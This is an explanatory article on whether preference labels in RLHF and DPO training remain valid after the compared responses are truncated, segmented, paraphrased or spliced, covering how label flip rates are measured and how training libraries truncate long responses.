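# When preference labels stay valid after the compared responses are transformed

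## What a preference label records and what it means to reuse one

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to continue text and then learns to give answers that people like. Developers rely on comparisons for the second stage. A person, or an AI judge standing in for one, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The prompt and its two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, form a *preference pair*, and the record of which response won is the *preference label*. The best-known way to train on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

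Preference labels are expensive to collect and text is easy to alter, so developers often alter the compared responses and keep the label. They truncate, split or reword responses, or join parts of them together, then train as if someone had compared the new versions. A label reused this way is an *inherited label*. Whether it is still valid depends on what the original comparison recorded.

### From a comparison to a training signal

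*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such collection. A team at NVIDIA took prompts that users had sent to chatbots, had two different models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked three to five annotators to compare the answers independently. Each annotator scored the pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or declared neither response valid, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. The team dropped every sample with a "neither" vote and kept the three scores that agreed best for each remaining sample. If those three lay more than two points apart, the team discarded the sample; otherwise it rounded their average. The team kept ties in the published dataset but excluded them from the training data. That left 40,476 samples, which took at least 120,000 judgments.

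A typical training run uses little of this detail. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that even projects with an eight-point scale have reduced the answers to a binary signal, and the standard losses don't use the written reasons. The resulting label is one bit attached to two complete texts. It doesn't record which sentence decided the preference or how the responses would have compared without their endings.

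As Lambert points out, "chosen" means only that a response is better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that training can succeed even when the chosen response is weak, because the model learns from the difference between the two responses. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took their chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and their rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family. AI judges have also largely replaced people in the public datasets. Lambert says most of the popular datasets now rely on a frontier model's ratings.

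To learn from such data, developers need an assumption about how quality turns into preference. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers $y_1$. The function $r(x,y)$ is a hidden score for the quality of a response, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each response's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50 percent chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent.

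A *reward model* estimates the hidden score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Developers fit it by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser) and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over pairs. The loss shrinks as the chosen response outscores the rejected one by a wider margin. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

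Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. They began with the same goal, high reward minus a penalty for drift, and wrote down its exact solution. In that solution the best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by a normalizing term $Z(x)$. Turned around, the equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, which both responses share, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. The result is the loss for *DPO*, direct preference optimization:

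$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The score $s_\theta$ replaces the reward model's output. Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives to a response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen reference copy. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to that copy. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, and the step is largest on pairs that the model currently orders against the label. These large steps are sensible when the label is right, but when it is wrong, they push the model away from a correct ordering.

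Neither loss contains a term for where the label came from, so whatever strings a developer puts in place of $y_w$ and $y_l$ count as the winner and loser. The probability of a response is a product over its *tokens* (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), so a single label applies to every token in those strings.

### Four ways to change the texts and keep the label

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. Response A reads: "I'm not sure there's a simple answer to that. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and can stop some blood pressure medicines from working properly. Check with a pharmacist before you take any." Response B reads: "Yes, you can take them together. Ibuprofen works well for headaches and muscle pain. Keep to the dose on the packet." The annotators read both to the end and prefer A.

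They have good grounds. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* lists high blood pressure drugs among those to mention to a doctor before starting ibuprofen. University of Michigan Health's *High Blood Pressure* warns that some over-the-counter medicines can raise blood pressure or interfere with blood pressure treatment, and includes ibuprofen among those patients may need to avoid. The closing advice in A also matches the NHS's *Taking ibuprofen and codeine with other medicines and herbal supplements*, which recommends checking with a pharmacist or doctor about tablets that combine the two painkillers.

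*Truncation* keeps only the first $t$ tokens of each response, leaving a pair of prefixes. It is necessary when a response exceeds the longest sequence the training software can handle, and shorter texts also take less computation to process. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) truncated responses partly to save resources and partly to remove what they regarded as noise in the later tokens.

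*Segmentation* divides each response into consecutive pieces, such as sentences or reasoning steps, and gives pairs of pieces the label of the complete pair. This turns one comparison into several, so the feedback applies to particular passages. Collecting such feedback directly is laborious. For example, the process reward models that Lambert describes score reasoning step by step and need supervision at the end of each step.

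*Paraphrase* rewords both responses while trying to keep their meaning, often by using another language model or by translating the text into a second language and back. It produces more training pairs from the same judgments and can make a reward model less dependent on surface features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes this dependence as a real weakness and reports large losses of accuracy under small, neutral edits. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On altered versions of a difficult set of chat comparisons, its accuracy fell by 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 for a model with standard training.

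*Splicing* combines passages from different texts into a new response, for instance by joining the opening of one response to the body of another. Developers can use it to create more data or to make pairs that differ in one chosen place, so that the label reflects only that difference.

All four can preserve the label on the ibuprofen pair or reverse it, depending on where the change falls.

| Transformation | A would probably still win | B would probably win |
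|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut after the second sentence, when A has named the risk | Cut after the first sentence, when a vague hedge faces a direct answer |
| Segmentation | Compare the second sentences, a warning against a remark on headaches | Compare the first sentences, with the label still favoring A |
| Paraphrase | Reword both and keep the warning | Reword A so loosely that the warning disappears |
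| Splicing | Add the pharmacist advice to the end of B; only A explains the risk | Exchange everything after the first sentences and let the label follow the openings |

### Three senses of validity

Developers who say a label "survives" a transformation may mean any of three things. *Judgment validity* means that a fresh judge who sees only the transformed pair would give the same label, allowing for ordinary disagreement between annotators. If the judge would reverse the label, the case is a *flip*. *Predictive validity* means that the transformed pair still contains enough information to work out which original response won. *Training validity* means that a model trained on transformed pairs with their original labels turns out well.

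Cutting the ibuprofen responses after their first sentences makes the three diverge. A judge comparing only the fragments would probably prefer the direct answer, which would flip the label. A program trained on thousands of medical comparisons may have learned that hesitant openings tend to precede careful answers. It would then still pick A, but its output would be a prediction about the missing text. A model trained on the shortened pair might learn to hesitate more, even though the pair no longer mentions blood pressure. Whether that improves the model depends on what it writes after the hesitation.

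Qi and colleagues scored truncated pairs with an existing DPO model, found that its ordering agreed well with the human labels for the full responses, and concluded that the early tokens are enough to assess which response is better. This conclusion reads like a claim of judgment validity, but the experiment measured predictive validity. No person or separate AI judge compared the truncated responses in that experiment.

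A preference label can remain correct after the responses are transformed and still be hard for a reward model to predict. In the math problems of RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, the chosen response always puts its final answer in a typeset box, and the rejected response always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats. The correct solution stayed correct, so a competent judge would return the same label, yet one reward model's ranking accuracy fell from above 95 percent to 73 percent. A label's predictive validity always depends on the model predicting it, and this model had evidently relied on the box.

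The same quirk works in the other direction. If we stripped each of those math responses down to its answer format, with no reasoning and no number, a one-line program that looks for the box would recover every original label. But a judge comparing an empty box with an empty heading would have no reason to prefer either.

Neither property guarantees good training, even for pairs that nobody has altered. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse unsafe requests, with refusals as the preferred responses, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The DPO loss rewards only a growing gap between the two responses, so both can become less likely while the gap widens, and other responses then become more likely. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can sharply raise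 the probability of "Yes". Razin and colleagues traced the effect to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model, and removing those pairs largely prevented the damage. A paraphraser that rewrites both responses in the same even style could therefore keep every label correct and still make the data worse for training.

Training through a separate reward model shows a similar gap. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tests a reward model made by compressing ground-truth scores without changing their order. This reward model ranked every pair correctly but produced a worse language model than less accurate reward models did, because its scores for good and bad outputs barely differed. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) likewise reports that reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best language models. Although these experiments varied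 the reward models and not the response texts, they show that recoverable labels do not guarantee a good trained model.

Training can also succeed when many labels are wrong. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) reversed 10, 20 or 30 percent of the labels in a set of 19,852 comparisons, which has the same effect as swapping the two texts and leaving the label in place. At 30 percent, a judge who could always identify the better response would match the recorded label in only 70 percent of pairs, so judgment validity and predictive validity both fail on the other 30 percent. They then trained a small language model with a version of DPO that gives less weight to labels the model strongly contradicts. A reward model compared its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unreversed labels. The new model won 53.4 percent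 of the comparisons with 10 percent of labels reversed, 53.7 percent with 20 percent reversed, and 55.1 percent with 30 percent reversed.

Some of that lead comes from the method itself, which won 52.8 percent with no labels reversed. Random reversals are also an easier test than a transformation that flips every pair with a hesitant opening, because the transformation's errors all push in the same direction. But on the same reversed labels, ordinary DPO won 45.9, 41.7 and 34.5 percent, which shows that whether labels are valid for training depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

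## How label flip rates are measured

The direct way to check an inherited label is to show people the transformed pair without the label and ask which response they prefer. A mismatch doesn't prove that the transformation flipped the preference, because people also disagree about unaltered pairs. A sound study therefore collects new judgments on both transformed and unaltered pairs, and uses the unaltered ones to estimate how much disagreement there would have been without the transformation.

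### Asking people again

Suppose a developer wants to know how many labels flip after cutting every response in a dataset to its first sentence. The developer first draws a random sample of the pairs that will go into training. If the dataset's makers discarded contested pairs, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference, the sample excludes those pairs too. Before seeing any results, the developer groups the sample by type of content, such as medical questions, code and refusals, then truncates a random half of each group and leaves the other half unchanged.

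The same annotators judge both halves, mixed together and under the same instructions. They should compare only the text they are shown, without guessing how a fragment would have continued.

Annotators who compare the transformed responses must not see the old labels, because they might well go along with them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people pick the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice on a separate page. In 200 trials, that page showed the response they had rejected and presented it as their choice. People failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps, and some went on to praise the response they had just rejected.

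Each annotator sees the two responses in random order. It also helps to repeat some pairs later with the order reversed, and to include a few pairs of identical responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes both checks in a study where people rated how similar two responses were. No repeat rating differed from the first by more than one point on a five-point scale, although similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference.

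Annotators also need a way to call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and in 63 percent of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, they mostly chose the same one. A study that scores every tie as a mismatch would therefore count many cases of mild hesitation as flips. The simplest treatment is to compute the flip rate only from judgments that choose an answer, and to report with it the share of ties among transformed and untouched pairs.

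The results also need to be broken down by type of content. The average flip rate could be low across the whole dataset but high for medical advice if many of the medical answers open with a hedge, as response A does in the ibuprofen pair.

### Correcting for baseline disagreement

Let $d_0$ be the share of new judgments that contradict the old label on untouched pairs, and let $d_T$ be the same share on transformed pairs. The flip rate, $f$, is the unknown.

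When the transformation leaves the preference alone, a new judgment contradicts the old label with probability $d_0$, just as it would on an untouched pair. When the transformation reverses the preference, the judgments that would have agreed now disagree and the others now agree, so the probability of a contradiction is $1-d_0$. Averaging over both cases gives

$$d_T = (1-f)\,d_0 + f\,(1-d_0) = d_0 + f\,(1-2d_0)$$

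and therefore

$$f = \frac{d_T - d_0}{1-2d_0}$$

If $d_0 = 0.32$ and $d_T = 0.40$, the rise is only 8 points, but the flip rate is $0.08/0.36$, or about 0.22. The division corrects for flips that errors hide. If the old labels and the new judgments are each wrong 20 percent of the time, they contradict each other when exactly one is wrong, which happens in $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32$ percent of cases. On a flipped pair, that same 32 percent of judgments match the old label by accident, so a flip raises disagreement from 32 to 68 percent, or 36 points.

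The correction also magnifies sampling error. With $n_0$ judgments on untouched pairs and $n_T$ on transformed ones, each on a different pair, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(f) \approx \frac{1}{1-2d_0}\sqrt{\frac{d_T(1-d_T)}{n_T} + \left(\frac{1-2d_T}{1-2d_0}\right)^2\frac{d_0(1-d_0)}{n_0}}$$

With 400 judgments in each arm, the standard error is 0.077, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.37. The developer would know that truncation flips some labels, but not whether it flips one in fourteen or more than one in three. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 percentage points would take about 3,600 judgments per arm. Having several people judge each pair gives less precision than the same number of judgments on separate pairs, because judgments of the same pair tend to be correlated. In that case the interval should be computed by resampling whole pairs.

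Noisier labels make the estimate much less precise. Wu's participants agreed with only 56.1 percent of the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of comparisons from Anthropic, which puts $d_0$ at 0.44. The same 8-point rise would then imply a flip rate of 0.66, but with 400 judgments per arm the margin is 0.42 either way, so the estimate is close to useless.

### Where the correction goes wrong

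The formula holds only if the new errors are independent of the old ones, favor neither response, and are as common on transformed pairs as on untouched pairs.

Truncation probably makes annotators err more often. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, asked four annotators to mark 48 AI answers to math and medical questions as correct, incorrect or erroneous. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.63 on the complete answers and 0.14 on the ten cut off by a length limit, though ten is a small sample. If truncation flipped no labels but raised the annotators' error rate from one in five to one in three, they would contradict the old labels in 40 percent of cases, and the formula would still report a flip rate of 22 percent.

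A second judgment of each transformed pair would expose the problem. Let $d_{TT}$ be how often two new judgments of the same transformed pair differ. Independent sources of disagreement combine by multiplying their values of $1-2d$, so if the old labels are as reliable as new judgments of untouched pairs, the estimate becomes

$$f = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \frac{1-2d_T}{\sqrt{(1-2d_0)(1-2d_{TT})}}\right]$$

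In the example, $d_{TT}$ is 0.44 and the estimate is correctly zero. When $d_{TT}$ equals $d_0$, the expression reduces to the simpler formula.

Annotators' errors can also favor one kind of response. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that in one safety dataset, the more inconsistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. As a hypothetical example, suppose annotators are wrong 10 percent of the time when the longer response is better and 50 percent of the time when the shorter one is better. If the longer response is better in 80 percent of pairs, the formula understates the flip rate by more than a third, even if the old labels are all correct.

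Independence fails if annotators copy a label they can see, or if the old and new annotators share a bias. If both groups overrate confident answers, they will agree on their mistakes, and $d_0$ will be misleadingly low. The study can then show how such annotators would label the new texts, but not whether those labels are correct.

Even when labeling errors meet its assumptions, the formula weights each pair by that pair's value of $1-2d_0$, so pairs that people judge reliably dominate the estimate. Transformations probably flip close calls most easily, and these get the least weight, so the formula probably underestimates the flip rate. Estimating the rate separately for slight and strong preferences, then averaging the two according to how common each is, reduces this bias.

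Forcing people to choose causes a different error. If a transformation makes two responses indistinguishable, people have to guess. Half of their guesses contradict the old label, so the formula gives a flip rate of 50 percent even though no preference has reversed. This would happen with the math responses stripped down to an empty box and an empty heading.

| Situation | $d_0$ | $d_T$ | Formula gives | True flip rate |
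|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Transformed texts are harder to judge | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Annotators favor longer responses, as described above | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Half of the annotators copy a visible label | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Flips hit 40% of slight preferences and 5% of strong ones* | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Every preference disappears and annotators must choose | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

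*With slight preferences making up 39 percent of pairs, and baseline disagreement of 0.41 on slight preferences and 0.26 on strong ones.

### How steady human preferences are

The disagreement rates for slight and strong preferences come from a repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, with one response written with access to their personal details and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0 percent. They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unstable and used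 only the strong ones to test their model.

The worked example uses the remaining 32 percent as $d_0$, but it isn't quite the right quantity. Some of the mismatches may not be reversals, because participants could answer "about the same" and a move from a preference to a tie counted as a mismatch. On the other hand, the test compared people with themselves, while a relabelling study usually compares different people, whose tastes differ as well. The test was also small. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95 percent interval for agreement would run from 57 to 79 percent.

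People can be inconsistent for different reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotations record no preference, and they sort annotations into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view but has to choose an answer. A *constructed preference* forms on the spot from whatever is salient, so it can change with the wording. A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the task, such as careless reading. A *genuine preference* reflects what the person values, although it may be vague.

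Ghafouri and colleagues looked for examples in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses out of 100, and found 44 cases where one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. The proportions in each class describe only the inconsistent cases, not preference data in general, and sorting the cases required interpretation. Inattention would explain many of them, though Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks. Incomplete reading is another possible explanation,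 since the mouse-tracking study *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators often decide before they finish the responses.

When people have no preference between two responses (a non-attitude), there is nothing to flip. They choose at random, so $1-2d_0$ is zero and the formula gives the pair no weight. The result is therefore the flip rate among pairs where people do have a preference. Multiplying that rate by the size of the whole dataset will overstate the number of real preferences that reversed.

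Constructed preferences are harder to deal with because a change of wording can alter the answer without altering the quality of the text. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the harm ratings the same person gave to prompts with equivalent meanings. The ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7 percent of 281 comparisons. Because nobody in that dataset rated an identical prompt twice, it's impossible to say how much of the difference came from the wording, so the result isn't strong evidence against reusing labels on paraphrases.

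### Studies that have relabelled transformed pairs

Very few studies have asked people to relabel transformed preference pairs, and the examples here all lack some part of the full design. *M-RewardBench* (2024) comes close. It translated the pairs in RewardBench, showed a sample to native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish with the two responses in random order, and compared their choices with the original labels. Most disagreements involved safety questions, where annotators preferred a helpful but harmful response to a refusal. The team attributed most of these to annotation error, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels.

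The conclusion that translation preserved the preferred response is plausible, but the study had no control arm in which annotators compared the untranslated responses. Translation may have caused the disagreement on some of these questions, but not on any where English speakers also prefer the harmful answer. Discussing the cases afterward can't settle this, because by then the annotators have learned which answer the team expected.

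*PairPref* (2026) includes both edited and unedited items, although its labels concern something slightly different. Each item pairs a remembered preference, such as a liking for very spicy food, with two situations. An assistant should act on the preference in one (the user is eating alone) but not in the other (the user is sharing the dish with someone who can't tolerate spicy food). The team revised situations in 107 of 200 sampled items and left the replies unchanged. Two annotators then judged every item without seeing the original labels, with the situations in random order. Both chose the original label for all 93 unrevised items, and both chose the opposite label for 16 of the 107 revised items.

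Because $d_0$ is zero, the flip rate needs no correction. After small edits to the context, 16 of 107 labels flipped (15 percent), even though the two annotators almost always agreed on this task. Editing might not explain all of the flips, because the items someone chose to revise may already have differed from the rest.

An older example concerns ratings of how similar two sentences are, which researchers had carried over from one language to another on the assumption that translation leaves them unchanged. *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023) tested this by having native speakers rate Chinese sentence pairs and their English translations, and the two sets of ratings differed substantially. Different people rated each language, so translation may not explain all of the difference.

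### Cheaper substitutes

AI judges are the best substitute because they can compare the transformed texts directly. They agree with people fairly well on ordinary responses. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on MT-Bench, a standard set of chat comparisons with expert human labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa (agreement corrected for chance), matched the human choice on 84.9 percent of the pairs that people hadn't called a tie.

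Estimating $d_0$ by asking the same model twice can miss its sensitivity to presentation. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that four small judges changed none of their verdicts on 100 pairs when the responses were shown again in the same order, but changed between 19 and 47 when the order was swapped. A developer who used the repeat test as the baseline would set $d_0$ to zero and could then count any sensitivity to presentation as a flip. Order also affects larger judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models choose between news summaries of similar length. The models chose by position rather than by summary in 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt layout. Letting the judges declare the summaries equal and having them reflect on each criterion reduced disagreement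 between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent. Some judges have very little position bias even without such changes. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 points of an even split between first and second place, compared with 19 points for Qwen 3 8B.

Transforming a response can also introduce judging errors. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), AI judges scored the answers of a dental hygiene coach, 35 of which broke off early. GPT-6.1 Sol rated the broken-off answers slightly higher for completeness than the finished ones (0.807 against 0.781), and Granite-4.2-30B gave both groups almost the same score for correctness. Errors also depend on the judge's instructions. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, found that judges checking answers against a short reference often marked true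 extra details as false. Asking about factual correctness instead reduced these errors for most combinations of judge and answering model.

Adding more AI judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, combined the answers of 32 models to questions about whether one sentence follows from another or which explanation fits a story. The panel reproduced the spread of human answers about as well as two to four independent people would have. Developers who use AI judges should show them each pair in both orders, allow ties, and have people judge a subset of the original and transformed pairs to check whether the AI judges make more errors on the transformed ones.

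Researchers can also check whether a transformation preserved a response's meaning. A failed check is a good reason to distrust the label, but a pass is only weak evidence that the preference is unchanged. The checks don't help with truncation, which removes meaning by design. Altered text also usually passes. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports five failures among 2,400 altered test questions. Researchers often assume that a response with the same meaning keeps the same label. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), for example, tests AI judges on reworded answers on the assumption that small changes of wording don't affect what people prefer.

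In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) also treated the original labels as correct after a transformation. They had a model paraphrase ten graded student essays and checked the results by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the original grade to only 40 percent of the paraphrases. The judge may have been wrong, or the original grades may no longer have fit, because they measured the quality of the writing and a language model's paraphrase of a twelve-year-old's essay may well be better written.

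Agreement with a reward model is weaker evidence, because the reward model usually learned from the labels in question. If it ranks the transformed responses as the old labels do, this shows only predictive validity. Disagreement is also weak evidence that a label is wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on the human labels in HH-RLHF, reversed the 25 percent of labels that the model contradicted, and used the result as ground truth. Some of those labels were surely wrong, but others may have been correct judgments of unusual pairs, and the reward model's rankings don't distinguish between the two.

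Downstream scores are the least informative. Training a language model on the revised HH-RLHF labels raised its win rate over the starting model from 51.0 to 55.7 percent, which suggests that the reversals did more good than harm but doesn't show how many were correct. Small numbers of flips can also have little effect on the usual scores. When Wu swapped 10 percent of the labels in a reward model's training data, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

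## Training on truncated responses

Researchers sometimes truncate preference pairs on purpose, for instance to find out which part of a response the preference comes from. Training software also truncates responses that exceed its length limit, which is probably far more common. Most of the evidence on both kinds of truncation consists of downstream scores.

### What training software does with long responses

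TRL, Hugging Face's open training library, has separate programs for DPO and reward models, and they handle long responses differently. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the DPO program keeps the first 1,024 tokens by default and cuts the rest. TRL's guide *reducing memory* explains that this limit covers the prompt and response together. The reward-model program has the same default limit, but according to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, it discards the whole pair if either response exceeds it. If a developer uses the same dataset for both programs, the DPO training data can therefore include shortened versions of pairs that are missing from the reward model's training data.

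Because the prompt counts toward the limit, a longer prompt leaves less room for the responses. After an 800-token prompt, each response gets 224 tokens. If one response has 200 tokens and the other has 500, the first stays whole and the second loses more than half its text, so the label now applies to a complete response paired with one that breaks off.

If the prompt alone fills the limit, truncation removes both responses entirely. The DPO score of an empty response is zero whatever the model's parameters, so the pair's loss is a constant $\log 2$ and the model learns nothing from it. The same is true when the two responses are identical up to the cut. Such pairs only waste computation. Truncation does harm when the remaining fragments still differ, but no longer in the way the label implies.

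TRL's developers have discussed changing this behavior. In March, *Remove truncation_mode from DPO* (albertvillanova, 2026) proposed removing the setting that lets users choose which end of a sequence to keep. Quentin Gallouédec, another TRL developer, replied by comparing other libraries. By default, torchtune keeps the start, and LLaMA-Factory mostly does too. Axolotl drops overlong pairs. OpenRLHF cuts the text and replaces the last token with the end-of-sequence marker, which a model produces when it has finished answering. Gallouédec thought dropping overlong examples made more sense than cutting them. albertvillanova agreed that a "drop" mode would be useful and closed the proposal without merging it. Hugging Face currently lists keeping the start as the only supported mode for DPO.

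The end marker that OpenRLHF adds to a truncated response changes what the model learns. DPO then also adjusts the probability of stopping at the cut, even mid-sentence, as if the response had ended there on purpose. Without the marker, the loss doesn't depend on whether the response should have ended there.

Length limits also vary widely between libraries. The example reward-model command in OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* sets a limit of 8,192 tokens, eight times TRL's default. A dataset that loses no text at this limit could lose a lot at TRL's default.

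Short chat data may never reach either limit. The mouse-tracking study *Tracing How Annotators Think* used 1,000 pairs from the "helpful" part of HH-RLHF, after excluding the longest tenth. The longest prompt in that sample had 231 words and the longest response had 338. At roughly four tokens for every three words, together they would total fewer than 800 tokens. Long programs and worked mathematics are much more likely to exceed the limits.

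Developers may not notice when responses are truncated, because cutting into text causes no error. Cutting into the tokens that represent an image can cause errors during training, so Hugging Face recommends switching off the length limit for models that read images. Developers can easily count the overlong pairs before training and, if there are many, raise the limit or drop those pairs. Dropping them keeps the remaining labels valid but skews the dataset toward tasks with short answers.

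Another TRL setting, off by default, can have a similar effect. It reduces the weight of tokens in the longer response that come after the length of the shorter one, and at its lowest value those tokens have no weight. In the ibuprofen pair, response A has 32 words and B has 21. Ignoring everything in A after word 21 would remove the advice to see a pharmacist and the last three words of the warning. The label would probably stay valid, because A would still say that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure.

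### How often a fragment agrees with the whole

A simple model gives the number of flips to expect if the opening of a response is like any other part. Suppose that differences in quality add up over the course of the responses, with A ahead in some places and B in others. Let $D$ be the difference in quality between the complete responses and $F$ the difference between the fragments, each containing a share $s$ of its response. Assume that the differences in separate parts are independent, equally variable and zero on average, and that there are enough parts for the totals to be roughly normal.

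When responses are cut at the halfway point, the kept and removed halves favor different responses 50 percent of the time. In half of those cases, the removed half has the larger difference. The preference between the fragments therefore disagrees with the preference between the full responses 25 percent of the time and agrees 75 percent of the time.

For other shares we need the correlation between $F$ and $D$. The missing text is independent of $F$, so the covariance of $F$ and $D$ is just the variance of $F$, which is $s$ times the variance of $D$. The correlation is therefore $s/\sqrt{s}=\sqrt{s}$. Now picture a random point on a plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the center. Up to scale, $F$ and $D$ are the point's coordinates along two lines that meet at an angle $\theta$, where $\cos\theta=\sqrt{s}$. Their signs differ only when the point falls in one of two opposite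 wedges, each of angle $\theta$, and this happens with probability $2\theta/2\pi$. So

$$P(\text{same sign}) = 1-\frac{\arccos\sqrt{s}}{\pi} = \frac12+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{\pi}$$

With a quarter of each response, the agreement is 67 percent.

Real responses are less disjointed than this. If a stronger model wrote A, A is probably better all the way through, and any passage gives some indication of the rest. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the variance in $D$ that comes from a quality common to all parts, so that its contribution grows in proportion to the amount of text. The correlation then rises from $\sqrt{s}$ to

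$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-\lambda(1-s)}}$$

and the probability of agreement is $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$.

| Share of each response kept | No shared quality ($\lambda=0$) | Half of the variance shared ($\lambda=0.5$) | Four-fifths shared ($\lambda=0.8$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 80% | 87% |
| 40% | 72% | 77% | 84% |
| 25% | 67% | 72% | 79% |
| 10% | 60% | 64% | 70% |

Subtracting any of these percentages from 100 gives the share of labels that would flip if an error-free judge compared only the fragments. Even when most of the quality is shared, cutting at the halfway point flips about one label in eight.

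Truncation mostly flips the labels of pairs that were close in overall quality. With no shared quality, if A leads overall by $d$ standard deviations, the fragments also favor A with probability $\Phi\big(d\sqrt{s/(1-s)}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When responses are cut at the halfway point, the fragments favor A 60 percent of the time if $d = 0.25$ and 98 percent of the time if $d = 2$. Truncation should therefore flip fewer labels in datasets that dropped contested pairs than in datasets that kept them.

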